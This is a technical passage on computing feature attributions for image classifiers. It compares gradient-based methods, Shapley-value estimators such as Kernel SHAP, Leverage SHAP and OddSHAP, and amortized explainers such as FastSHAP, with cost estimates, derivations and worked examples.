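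**DeepSHAP** runs the network on the image and on a baseline. In the backward pass, it replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, which avoids the zero slope of a saturated unit. It averages the results over a set of baselines, often taken from the data. It computes Shapley values for small parts of the network and combines them as if the parts were linear, so the result is an approximation with no general guarantee of accuracy.

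**GradientSHAP**, also known as expected gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. For each gradient, it draws a random baseline and a random point on the line between that baseline and the image, so it doesn't need a full set of steps for every baseline. Sarpong and Commey classify DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP as variants of the Shapley value.

| Method | Evaluations per image | ImageNet, one class | Equals the Shapley value for |
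|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient × difference from baseline | 3 | 64 minutes | linear models |
| Relevance propagation | 3 | 64 minutes | linear models with a zero baseline |
| Grad-CAM | 1 to 3 | 21 to 64 minutes | no general class of models |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 150 | 2.2 days | no general class of models |
| DeepSHAP, 100 baselines | 300 | 4.4 days | sums of one-feature functions |
| Integrated Gradients, 200 steps | 600 | 8.9 days | sums of one-feature functions and products of features |
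| Smoothed Integrated Gradients, 50 × 200 | 30,000 | 1.2 years | no general class of models |

### Classes, memory and chunks

The extra backward pass for each class adds much more computation with Integrated Gradients, which needs one at every step. Explaining all 1,000 classes with 200 steps takes about 400,000 evaluations per image, or 16 years for ImageNet, compared with 36 days for 2,440 masked copies per image. But explaining why the classifier chose "fox" over "cat" takes only one backward pass from the difference between the two logits.

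Computing derivatives also requires more memory. A forward pass can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs many of them again. The convolutions in ResNet-50 produce about 11 million activations per image, which take up 44 MB at four bytes each. Processing all 200 steps for one image at once requires storing nearly 9 GB of activations. A batch of 64 images would require 570 GB, far more than the 40 GB on the processor that Myana and colleagues used.

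Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, avoids running out of memory by slicing the expanded input into chunks, processing them one after another and combining the results (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, *Captum*, 2020). This works for Integrated Gradients because the method is a sum over steps, which can be added in any order. Memory then limits the chunk size, not the number of steps. The amount of computing stays the same, but very small chunks can slow the job by leaving the processor partly idle.

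Captum can also spread one image's steps over several processors. Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran 2,990 steps on one image with the network VGG-19, which took 41.6 seconds on one processor and 15.1 seconds on eight, less than a threefold speedup. For a whole dataset, it is more efficient to give each processor its own images. Eight processors working separately would finish eight images in about 42 seconds, or 5.2 seconds per image.

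### Noisy maps and arbitrary baselines

Gradient maps often look like scattered specks. Training optimizes for correct outputs and does not directly control how smoothly they vary with the input, so the gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical. Integrated Gradients reduces some of this noise by averaging gradients along a path from a baseline image to the input, but it can also add noise, because on much of the path the logit barely changes and the gradients carry little information.

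Myana and colleagues try to suppress the noise without extra steps. At each step, their method (ERIG) divides the change in the logit among the features, with weights proportional to exp(g_i²/τ), where g_i is the gradient for feature i and a larger τ makes the weights more even. Each step takes about 25% longer than in Integrated Gradients. On six ImageNet networks, the maps overlapped the objects about 28% better than those of the next-best method and were on average 55 times as stable under small changes to the image.

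High stability doesn't by itself show that a map is useful. A map that gave every feature the same score would be perfectly stable but uninformative, and some of the stability measures also improve when the scores get smaller. On ResNet-101, ERIG beat the next-best method by a factor of more than 100 on absolute change but about 12 on relative change. The weights are all positive, so at any one step every feature gets a score of the same sign. They also add up to 1, so the scores add up to the change in output even with a single step. Passing the sum check is therefore no evidence that the method is accurate.

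Elaborate paths do not reliably give steadier maps either. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) replaces the straight line with a path along which the model's prediction moves towards equal probabilities for all classes. In tests on six networks, its typical map changed less than that of Integrated Gradients on two networks and more on the other four.

Their method also addresses the problem of choosing a baseline. In Integrated Gradients, a feature that equals its baseline value scores exactly zero, because the formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i. *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* (Henry, Ruget and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a path method without a user-defined baseline. GradientSHAP instead averages over many baselines, which requires computing more gradients. Masking would also require choosing a baseline.

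### Tests with random weights

A map can look convincing because it traces the edges in the photograph, regardless of what the classifier has learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a method explains the classifier, its maps should change in both tests.

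The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation, which removes negative signals during the backward pass and produces very crisp pictures, failed because its maps hardly changed when the later layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result because its maps could still look like the input after the weights were randomized.

Part of that resemblance comes from the multiplication by x_i − x′_i. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, every background pixel scores zero with a black baseline, whatever the weights are. Changing the weights may completely change the remaining scores, but a display of their absolute values will still resemble the digit. Comparing the signed scores on the digit would show the change.

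In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues raised the more general objection that randomising the later layers leaves the earlier ones intact, and channels that were strongly active there tend to keep a strong influence on the output. A correct map should therefore keep some of its structure, so the size of the change is a poor way to rank methods. The test can still catch methods whose maps barely depend on the weights. Running it on 100 images takes seconds with a plain gradient.

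### Stability when the image changes

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested whether attribution maps survive changes that a camera or a website might make to an image. They rotated images by 15 degrees, shifted them by 20 pixels, brightened them, added noise and compressed them as JPEG files. They compared the maps from before and after each change only if the predicted class stayed the same. The test covered four networks and about 70,000 images from three datasets.

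The overall score is the average of three measures: the structural similarity of the two maps, the agreement between their rankings of features, and the overlap between their 100 highest-scoring features. The ranking measure runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning no correlation. The ImageNet results were:

| Method | Structure | Ranking | Top-100 overlap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
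| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The ranking figure for Integrated Gradients is a correlation of only about 0.2 on the usual scale from −1 to 1. An overlap of 0.060 means that the two lists of 100 features share about 11. Such weak agreement is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from individual pixels.

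However, the comparison favours coarse maps. When an image rotates or shifts, a correct map should move with it, but the study compares the maps position by position without realigning them. A 20-pixel shift is smaller than the width of one Grad-CAM cell, but it moves every score in a pixel-level map. Summing the Integrated Gradients scores within 32-pixel squares before comparing them would separate the effect of the method from that of the resolution. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also stress that a stable map can still be wrong, since it can highlight the same irrelevant area every time.

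### When the low price buys a different quantity

The two-feature network shows how far derivatives can be from Shapley values. With a zero baseline, multiplying the gradient by the input gives scores of 3 × 5 = 15 for x₁ and 1 × (−4) = −4 for x₂. Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and DeepSHAP with the same single baseline also give 15 and −4. The scores add up to 11, as they should.

The logit is 0 with both features masked, 15 with only x₁ visible, 2 with only x₂ visible and 11 with both visible, so the Shapley values are 12 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The derivative methods give different values because masking x₁ alone switches off the second hidden unit, which stays on along the whole straight line to the image. Four derivative methods can therefore agree with one another and all differ from the Shapley values.

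Derivatives fail if part of the system works in discrete steps. The slope of a threshold is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so a backward pass through it returns nothing useful. A decision tree that classifies features from a neural network has this problem, though masking still works on such a system.

Even where derivatives are available, how much computation they save depends on the method. Integrated Gradients with 200 steps takes 600 evaluations, while sampling 12 random orders of the squares in a 7 × 7 grid takes 589. The sampled estimates are noisy, but their average over repeated runs is the Shapley value of each square. Integrated Gradients produces much finer maps with no random variation, but they show a different quantity.

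For 3,000 images that people will study closely, 200-step Integrated Gradients takes 30 minutes, while running the model on 2,440 masked copies of each image takes two hours. Masking is worth the extra hour and a half if the goal is to see how the model's output changes when parts of the image are removed.

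## Estimating attributions from masked copies

Masking works even when the classifier runs behind a web service that returns only its outputs. The number of evaluations a masking method needs depends on which masked copies it uses and how much information each one provides.

### Random orders

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values by averaging over a few random orders of revealing the players, which takes rd + 1 evaluations for r orders. *Stochastic Amortization* (2024) calls this the classic estimator.

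The estimate is unbiased, but its random error shrinks slowly as the number of orders grows. If a player's score from a single order has variance σ², the sum of r independent scores has variance rσ². Dividing the sum by r to get the average divides the variance by r², which leaves σ²/r. The typical error is therefore σ/√r, the same square-root rule as for averages over images.

In the garbage-truck example, a single order gives the watermark a score of 1 or 4, so σ is 1.5. Reducing the typical error to 0.15 takes 100 orders. With 196 regions, 100 orders take 19,601 evaluations per image, or 291 days for ImageNet. Halving that error would take more than three years.

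Running each order in reverse as well improves the estimate with little extra computation. The watermark adds 1 in the order truck, watermark, street and 4 in the reverse order, which average to its Shapley value of exactly 2.5. In that example, the average is exact for every region and every pair of opposite orders. When two players produce an effect together, whichever appears second gets the credit, so reversing the order gives it to the other one. Effects that need three or more players still leave some error.

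### Random masks

A random mask can help score every player, whereas each masked copy in permutation sampling helps score only the player just revealed and the one revealed next. RISE, which Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced in 2018, draws a coarse random grid, usually 7 × 7, in which each cell is visible with probability one half. It smoothly enlarges the grid to the image's size, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, which would take 59 and 119 days respectively for ImageNet.

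RISE ranks regions but does not measure their contributions. If all eight masked copies in the garbage-truck example are equally likely, the average logit is 9 with the truck visible, 7.75 with the watermark visible and 6.75 with the street visible. The street looks almost as important as the watermark because every score includes the overall average of 6.5. Subtracting the average logit with the region hidden gives 5 for the truck, 2.5 for the watermark and 0.5 for the street. These differences, called Banzhaf values, equal the Shapley values here but can differ from them when an effect depends on three or more regions together.

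### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP also learns about every player from each copy, and it estimates Shapley values. It relies on a 1988 theorem by Abraham Charnes and colleagues, which says that the Shapley values are the coefficients of a particular weighted regression. The regression approximates the value function by a constant plus a score x_i for each visible player. It chooses the scores that minimise

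$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S} x_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(s) = \frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)},$$

subject to the constraint that they add up to v(N) − v(∅).

The proof compares two players, i and j. At the minimum, the weighted errors of the copies that show i have the same sum as those of the copies that show j. Copies that show both players cancel. The weights of the copies that show i but not j add up to 1/d, and rearranging gives

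$$x_i - x_j = d\Bigl(\sum_{S\ni i,\; S\not\ni j} w(|S|)\,v(S) \;-\; \sum_{S\ni j,\; S\not\ni i} w(|S|)\,v(S)\Bigr).$$

Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same expression, because the combined coefficient of a copy that shows i but not j is d × w(|S|). The difference between any two regression scores therefore equals the difference between the corresponding Shapley values. The regression scores and the Shapley values also have the same total, so they are equal.

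With three players, every weight is 1/6. The two copies that show the truck but not the watermark have logits of 8 and 9, and the two that show the watermark but not the truck both have logits of 6. The formula gives 3 × (17 − 12)/6 = 2.5, which is the difference between the truck's Shapley value of 5 and the watermark's 2.5.

The full regression needs a masked copy for every subset of regions, so Kernel SHAP fits it to a sample of subsets instead. It draws each subset with a probability proportional to its weight, which favours copies that hide almost all the regions or almost none. With 196 regions, about 17% of the sampled copies show or hide just one region.

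When the number of copies is large enough to cover every subset of a certain size, the SHAP library runs all of those subsets instead of drawing at random. By default, it runs 2,440 copies for 196 regions. Of these, 392 show only one region or hide only one, and the other 2,048 are drawn at random from subsets of the remaining sizes.

Solving the regression for 196 regions takes about 94 million operations, far fewer than one forward pass of ResNet-50 requires. With a fixed grid, a program could avoid repeating this work for every image by using the same masks throughout and preparing the solution once. The saving would not be worthwhile for a dataset-wide average, because the sampling errors would be correlated across images and might not cancel.

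### Why pairing helps

The library also pairs its samples. For each set S it draws, it runs a second copy that shows exactly the players S hides. Musco and Witter found that pairing cut their estimator's error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size they tried.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why. Writing S^c for the players outside S, any value function splits into two parts:

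$$v_{\text{odd}}(S) = \frac{v(S) - v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S) = \frac{v(S) + v(S^c)}{2}.$$

Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. Reversing an order replaces each set of visible players with its complement, so the even part's contributions to a player's score in the two orders cancel. With paired samples, the regression fits the two parts separately, so the even part does not affect the scores. A paired regression with one term per player therefore gives the same scores as one that also has a term for every pair of players.

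Pairing does not always help, because it halves the number of independent draws. Li, Yu and Low (2026) worked out in *Adalina* when pairing reduces the error of unbiased estimators. It always does if the output never changes sign, as with a probability, but it can increase the error if copies and their complements tend to have outputs of opposite sign, which can happen with logits. For regression-based estimators, Fumagalli and colleagues found that unpaired sampling did worse than paired sampling on all their datasets.

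### How LIME's regression differs

LIME also fits an additive model to masked copies, but it weights the copies differently and does not require the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅). Its standard image software hides each superpixel with probability one half and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. By default, it runs the classifier on 1,000 copies per image, which would take 15 days for ImageNet. With 196 superpixels, nearly all the random copies show between 40% and 60% of them. LIME therefore describes how the classifier behaves when about half the picture is missing, while Kernel SHAP covers copies ranging from one visible region to one hidden region.

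If an effect needs ten regions to be visible together and each copy shows each region with probability one half, only about one copy in 1,024 will show all ten. LIME's thousand copies would therefore contain about one example. If the number of visible regions were instead equally likely to take any value, about one copy in eleven would show all ten.

LIME's approach has an advantage in predicting the output for a randomly masked input. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on language models in which a sparse linear regression, similar to LIME, predicted such outputs much better than SHAP scores did. SHAP sometimes did worse than always predicting the average output. Shapley values are computed with weights that give much less importance to half-masked inputs, so these results do not mean that the values were wrong.

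### Leverage SHAP

Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities are a rule of thumb. Musco and Witter replaced them with leverage scores, a standard measure of how strongly each row of data can influence a regression. They proved that a copy showing s of the d players has a leverage score of

$$\binom{d}{s}^{-1}.$$

The scores of all the copies that show the same number of regions add up to 1, so each number gets the same share of the samples. The program picks a number between 1 and d − 1 uniformly at random, then picks a random set of that many regions to show. With 196 regions, about half the copies show between a quarter and three quarters of the image, compared with 19% under Kernel SHAP's probabilities. The regression then reweights the copies to correct for the change in sampling probabilities.

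The method, Leverage SHAP, has a guarantee. With on the order of d log d + d/ε evaluations, it very probably finds scores whose weighted squared error in the full regression is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The guarantee concerns how well the additive model fits the logits, not the accuracy of each score. Musco and Witter derive a bound on the scores from it:

$$\sum_i (\tilde\phi_i - \phi_i)^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma \sum_i \phi_i^2 .$$

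Here γ compares the part of the logits that the best additive model leaves unexplained with the part it explains. If ε is 0.05 and γ is 2, the total squared error can be 10% of the total squared scores, and all of that error may fall on one region. Strong interactions make γ larger, and calculating γ exactly requires all the subsets.

In tests on eight tabular datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the average error of the SHAP library. On the largest dataset, which had 101 features, Leverage SHAP's squared error relative to the true scores was 0.014 with ten evaluations per feature. The error was 0.023 for the library and 0.118 for Kernel SHAP without pairing or the library's other refinement. The models were ensembles of decision trees, so these results may not hold for image networks.

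#### Scoring 150,528 features

For single features, even d log d comes to about 1.8 million evaluations per image, ignoring constants. These would take half an hour per image and 73 years for ImageNet. The regression also needs a matrix with 1.8 million rows and 150,528 columns, which takes up about 1 TB at four bytes per entry. Solving the regression directly takes on the order of md² operations, or 4 × 10¹⁶. A processor that performs 10¹³ operations a second would need more than an hour per image, longer than the evaluations take. Iterative solvers can reduce the work of the regression, but not the number of evaluations.

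### Thousands of players

A simpler estimator avoids the regression altogether. It keeps a running average for each player:

$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{d} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{S} \frac{v(S)}{q_{|S|}} \times \begin{cases} \;\;\,1/|S| & \text{if } i \text{ is visible} \\ -1/(d-|S|) & \text{if } i \text{ is hidden,} \end{cases}$$

where the sum runs over the m sampled copies and q_s is the probability of drawing a copy of size s. This estimator is unbiased and needs only about md operations. Researchers call it unbiased Kernel SHAP.

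*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) analysed the regressions and the running averages together and proved the first finite-sample guarantees for Kernel SHAP. In the worst case, its bound for Kernel SHAP is higher than its bound for Leverage SHAP by a factor of about log d. For some value functions, the Kernel SHAP bound is lower by a factor of up to about d/log d. The bounds depend on the logits of all the subsets, so a user can compare the methods with them but cannot use them to work out how many copies to run.

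Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on ten images from MNIST, with 64 features each, and ten from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 features each. They explained boosted decision trees, so they could compare the estimates with exact Shapley values. Their methods beat the SHAP library on both datasets. For the same number of samples, regression was more accurate than running averages but slower, and the difference in speed grew with the number of features. With 100,000 samples, solving the CIFAR-10 regression takes about 10¹² operations, compared with 3 × 10⁸ for the running averages.

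To handle 3,072 features, Chen and colleagues had to rewrite the sampling software to avoid calculating the number of ways to choose half of them. That number has 923 digits, which is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic.

#### Estimators with linear memory

Li and colleagues asked how accurate an estimator can be if its memory grows only in proportion to the number of players. They found that the best probabilities for the running average make q_s proportional to 1/√(s(d − s)). With these probabilities, the number of evaluations needed for a given total error grows in proportion to d rather than d log d, if the model's outputs are bounded.

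The Adalina method reduces the noise further by subtracting the average logit, estimated from the same masked copies, from every logit. The main term in the variance is proportional to the mean square of the logits, so an estimator is noisy if the logits are all large, even if they hardly differ. Subtracting a constant from every logit does not change the Shapley values.

In the garbage-truck example, the values for the six copies between the empty and the full image have a mean square of 50.3. Subtracting their average of 6.7 from each value reduces the mean square to 5.9, so the main term in the variance falls by a factor of more than eight.

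Adalina stores three numbers per feature, which is under 2 MB for 150,528 features, compared with 1 TB for the regression matrix. It still needs many evaluations. Li and colleagues used 20 per feature in their CIFAR-10 test, or 61,440 for each explanation of 3,072 features. That takes about a minute per image, or two and a half years for a dataset the size of ImageNet. At 20 evaluations per feature, each map of 150,528 features would take 50 minutes.

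Li and colleagues found that unbiased Kernel SHAP could be significantly more accurate than Adalina for estimating Shapley values. The version they tested subtracts an amount proportional to the number of visible players, which suits a model whose output rises steadily as more of the input appears. Simply adding pairing to Adalina gains nothing, because a constant already cancels within each pair. They suggest running Adalina on the odd part of the value function instead.

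### Correcting a simple model by sampling

Regression MSR carries the idea of subtraction further. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit a simple model f to the logits of the masked copies. The model can be any kind whose Shapley values are easy to compute exactly, such as a linear model or an ensemble of decision trees. Since Shapley values are additive,

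$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f) .$$

The program computes the first term exactly and estimates the second with running averages. The variance then depends on f's errors instead of on the logits. In the garbage-truck example, subtracting the best additive model lowers the mean square from 50.3 to 1.2. If f fits poorly, the correction is noisier, but it still moves the estimate towards the true Shapley values.

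To keep the estimate unbiased, the program must not correct a model with the copies it was trained on. Witter and colleagues split the copies into ten groups, train ten models on nine groups each, correct each model with the group it has not seen, and average the results. For ImageNet, this requires 12.8 million small models, which add 15 days on one processor if each takes a tenth of a second to train. Training a single model on all the copies is faster, but with decision trees the error of the estimate was typically 1.8 times as large.

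With 40 evaluations per player and trees as the simple model, the method's average squared error was 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than that of Kernel SHAP and 3.4 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP. The advantage grew with more samples. With few samples, the trees fit badly and the method did worse than Kernel SHAP. At 40 evaluations per player, an image with 196 regions needs 7,840 evaluations, and ImageNet would take 116 days.

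These gains would probably be smaller for an image classifier. All eight datasets were tabular, and for those with at least 30 features, the model being explained was a random forest, which is made of decision trees and therefore easy for other trees to approximate.

### Assuming that few terms matter

The methods described so far work for any value function, though better for some than others. Sparse methods assume that a few terms determine the output, and search for those terms.

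They usually write the value function as a sum of parity terms, one for each set T of players:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T} \beta_T\,(-1)^{|S\cap T|} .$$

Each term is +β_T when an even number of the players in T are visible and −β_T when an odd number are. This is a form of Fourier transform. Once the coefficients are known, the Shapley values follow from a short sum:

$$\phi_i = -2 \sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\text{ odd}} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|} .$$

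In the garbage-truck example, the watermark's own coefficient is −1.25 and the coefficient for all three regions is 0, so the watermark's score is 2.5. If only a few hundred coefficients are nonzero, the sum is quick to compute even for thousands of players. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves a bound on how much the scores change when small coefficients are left out, which depends on the combined size of the discarded terms.

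ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, finds the terms by fitting boosted decision trees to the outputs for random masks. It then extracts the coefficients from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in their tests on film reviews and captioned photographs. In both tasks, when a large group of features mattered, more than 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one member mattered too. The method relies on this pattern, and trees suit it because they build up groups one feature at a time.

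The photograph test used CLIP as the model and 60 to 85 image patches and words as the players. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many evaluations as SPEX, an earlier sparse method, to predict the masked outputs equally well. Estimating Shapley values is a different task, and according to Witter and colleagues, ProxySPEX is more accurate at it than Kernel SHAP only up to about five evaluations per player, or 980 for 196 regions. Its errors do not vanish with more samples, because it never corrects the trees' errors.

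*SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2024) describes a method that saves more computation. It approximates the predictor once as a sparse sum and reuses that sum for every input. This would be ideal for a million images, but it requires features with two possible values, or categories and ranges that can be coded that way. The paper's theoretical argument concerns fully connected networks with such inputs. Colour values could be split into ranges, but the number of terms would be enormous. Even with a single yes-or-no value for each of the 150,528 features, there are 11 billion pairs. For images, a more natural yes-or-no feature is whether each region is visible. The value function then changes with every photograph, so the sum computed for one can't be reused for another.

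#### When sparsity fails

A simple effect can require many parity terms. If the logit rises only when ten particular regions are all visible, writing this effect as a sum of parity terms takes 1,024 coefficients of equal size, and keeping only the largest 200 would discard most of the effect.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight value functions. One value function came from a vision transformer that classified ImageNet images divided into a 4 × 4 grid, so they could compute exact Shapley values from all 65,536 subsets of regions. One method in the comparison treats every interaction of five or more players as zero. It was very accurate on most of the tree-based models, but on the vision transformer its squared error was about 15 times that of Leverage SHAP. They confirmed that such large interactions are negligible in tree models but not in deep networks.

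The paper's own method, OddSHAP, uses sparsity by fitting boosted trees to paired samples and picking out the largest parity terms with an odd number of players. It includes these terms in the weighted regression alongside one term for each player. Because it still solves the regression, its estimates approach the true Shapley values as the sample grows, even if the trees picked the wrong terms. The table shows results with about 100 evaluations per player.

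| Estimator | Squared error on the vision transformer | Average rank on eight value functions |
|---|---|---|
| OddSHAP | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 |
| Regression MSR with trees | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 |
| Leverage SHAP | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 |
| Boosted trees without correction | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 |
| Permutation sampling | 12 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 |
| Sparse Fourier method of Gorji and colleagues | 490 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1 |

Correcting the trees reduced their error on the vision transformer to less than a quarter of what it had been. The sparse Fourier method came last overall, and its error on this network was 140 times that of Leverage SHAP. This network is the most relevant test in the comparison, though it is only one image model with 16 players.

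### Choosing an estimator

The choice of method depends mainly on the number of evaluations per player. If the budget covers all 2^d subsets of the d players, the attributions can be computed exactly, so there is no reason to estimate them. A budget of 2,440 evaluations is enough for up to 11 players. For more players, the experiments suggest the thresholds below, shown with the evaluation times for 196 regions.

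| Evaluations per player | Reasonable choice | 3,000 images | All of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | Boosted trees, or fewer regions | 49 minutes | 15 days |
| 10 to 40 | Leverage SHAP with pairing | 1.6 to 6.5 hours | 29 to 116 days |
| 40 to 100 | Regression MSR with trees | 6.5 to 16 hours | 116 to 291 days |
| 100 or more | OddSHAP or Regression MSR with trees | at least 16 hours | at least 291 days |

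The boundaries are approximate because they come mostly from tabular data. When compute is limited, using fewer regions, such as a 7 × 7 grid, is often better than changing the estimator.

For dataset-wide averages, an unbiased estimator such as permutation sampling is preferable, with one ordering of the players per image. With several thousand players, a regression may take too much memory or time, and keeping running averages avoids both problems. Every estimator here needs too many evaluations to score all 150,528 features individually, so derivatives are the practical choice at that resolution.

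## Training a network to output attributions in one pass

Estimators that use masked copies process every image independently. Given two photographs of the same garbage truck taken a second apart, Kernel SHAP runs the classifier on 2,440 masked copies of each, although the two attributions are almost certainly alike. Amortisation avoids this repetition by training a second network, called the explainer, on many images to predict an image's attribution. Each explanation then takes one forward pass. With an explainer about as large as the classifier, attributions for the ImageNet training set take 21 minutes, plus the time to train the explainer.

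The method depends on similar images having similar attributions. Jethani and colleagues point out that if the output for each masked copy changes continuously with the image, so do the Shapley values, because they are weighted sums of those outputs. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, so a good explainer exists, but training may not find it. An explainer is trained on few examples of a rare pattern, such as a watermark that appears on one image in a thousand, so it may be least reliable on the faults that are hardest to find in other ways.

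### Early explainer networks

In 2017, Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal trained a network to output a mask marking the part of an image that was important to a classifier's prediction. The training favoured small masks that preserved the prediction when only the marked area was visible and destroyed it when only that area was hidden. They ran the original classifier on the altered images, which were unlike any in its training data.

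L2X, which Jianbo Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two networks together. A selector picks a fixed number of features from each input, and a predictor predicts the label from those features alone. INVASE, a similar method, replaces the fixed number with a penalty for each selected feature. Masked inputs are in-distribution for the predictor because it trains on them.

CXPlain, by Patrick Schwab and Walter Karlen (2019), computes attributions for the training images by hiding each region and recording how much worse the classifier does, then trains a network to reproduce those attributions. Other attribution methods could also supply the training data, but accurate Shapley values for many images would take far too long to compute.

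### How a selector can signal the class

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) identifies a serious fault in methods that train a selector and a predictor together. Suppose the classes are "garbage truck" and "carton", and the selector may reveal one pixel. The selector receives the whole photograph, so it can determine the class itself, then reveal the top left pixel for every truck and the top right pixel for every carton. The predictor learns that a visible top left pixel means "truck", whatever its colour. The predictions are perfect, but the explanation for every truck is its top left pixel, even if that pixel shows only sky.

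This happened when Jethani and colleagues allowed L2X to select only one pixel from each MNIST digit, and the predictor reached 96% accuracy. They also proved that if the image determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under an INVASE-style penalty never selects more than one feature. ImageNet meets the second condition, with 1,000 classes and 150,528 features. Even if each image is divided into only 196 regions, the selector can choose among 19,110 pairs of regions to signal the class.

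Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, for example, the result of a troponin blood test may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. A selector can use the troponin result to choose the appropriate scan and reveal only that scan to the predictor. The predictor then infers the troponin result from the choice of scan, and the explanation omits troponin.

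REAL-X keeps the selector from signaling the class through its choice of which pixels to reveal. It trains the predictor only on random masks, in which each feature is visible with probability one half. These masks don't depend on the image, so the predictor has to learn from the values of the visible features. The selector therefore can't improve the prediction by revealing an uninformative pixel, such as one of sky.

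### FastSHAP's loss

FastSHAP also keeps the explainer from influencing the model that evaluates masked copies. Instead of selecting features, its explainer outputs a score for every player. Write φ̂_i(x, y; θ) for the score it gives player i on image x and class y, where θ stands for the network's weights. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[\Bigl(v_{x,y}(S) - v_{x,y}(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \hat\phi_i(x,y;\theta)\Bigr)^2\Bigr] .$$

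The expectations run over the training images, the classes and random sets of visible players, drawn with Kernel SHAP's probabilities.

For a single image and class, FastSHAP's training loss is the same weighted regression that Kernel SHAP solves, and its only minimum is the exact Shapley values, provided the scores have the correct sum. Kernel SHAP solves this regression separately for every image, whereas FastSHAP trains one network to minimize the average loss over all images. A sufficiently flexible network can reach the minimum for every image, in which case it outputs exact Shapley values. Training uses the outputs for masked copies of each image, with no Shapley values as labels, and a few copies per image are enough for each training step.

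In the garbage-truck example, all six masked copies between the empty and the full image are equally likely. The Shapley values of 5, 2.5 and 0.5 predict a rise of 7.5 when the truck and the watermark are visible, but the actual rise is 7. Averaging the squared gaps over the six copies gives a loss of 1.17. The scores from the first random order, 6, 1 and 1, have the same sum but a loss of 2.33.

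The loss stays above zero even for the exact values, because adding up scores cannot reproduce the interaction between the truck and the watermark. The error depends on the excess over this minimum. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, proved that if the scores have the correct sum,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert \hat\phi - \phi \bigr\rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{2 H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)} , \qquad H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1} ,$$

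where L* is the loss of the exact Shapley values. For the scores 6, 1 and 1, the right-hand side is 1.87, which is exactly their distance from the Shapley values.

With 196 regions, the factor 2H is about 11.7. If the value function is a probability and the excess loss is 0.001, the typical error is up to 0.008 per region. If the scores add up to 1, the average score is only 0.005, so the map can be poor even when the loss is very close to the minimum. A user can't calculate the excess from the training loss because L* is unknown.

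### Making the scores add up

Nothing in an ordinary network forces its scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅). FastSHAP can correct them by dividing the shortfall equally among the players:

$$\hat\phi_i \;\leftarrow\; \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{d}\Bigl(v(N) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{j} \hat\phi_j\Bigr) .$$

If an explainer gives the truck, the watermark and the street scores of 6, 3 and 0.5, their sum is 9.5 instead of 8. The correction subtracts 0.5 from each, leaving 5.5, 2.5 and 0. Jethani and colleagues proved that this step never increases the total squared error, which here falls from 1.25 to 0.5. An individual score can still become less accurate, as the street's does.

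The correction helps most when the network trains with it. On census data, the average distance from the true Shapley values was 0.050 without the correction, 0.041 when the researchers applied it only after training, and 0.023 when they also applied it during training. Penalizing incorrect sums was less effective.

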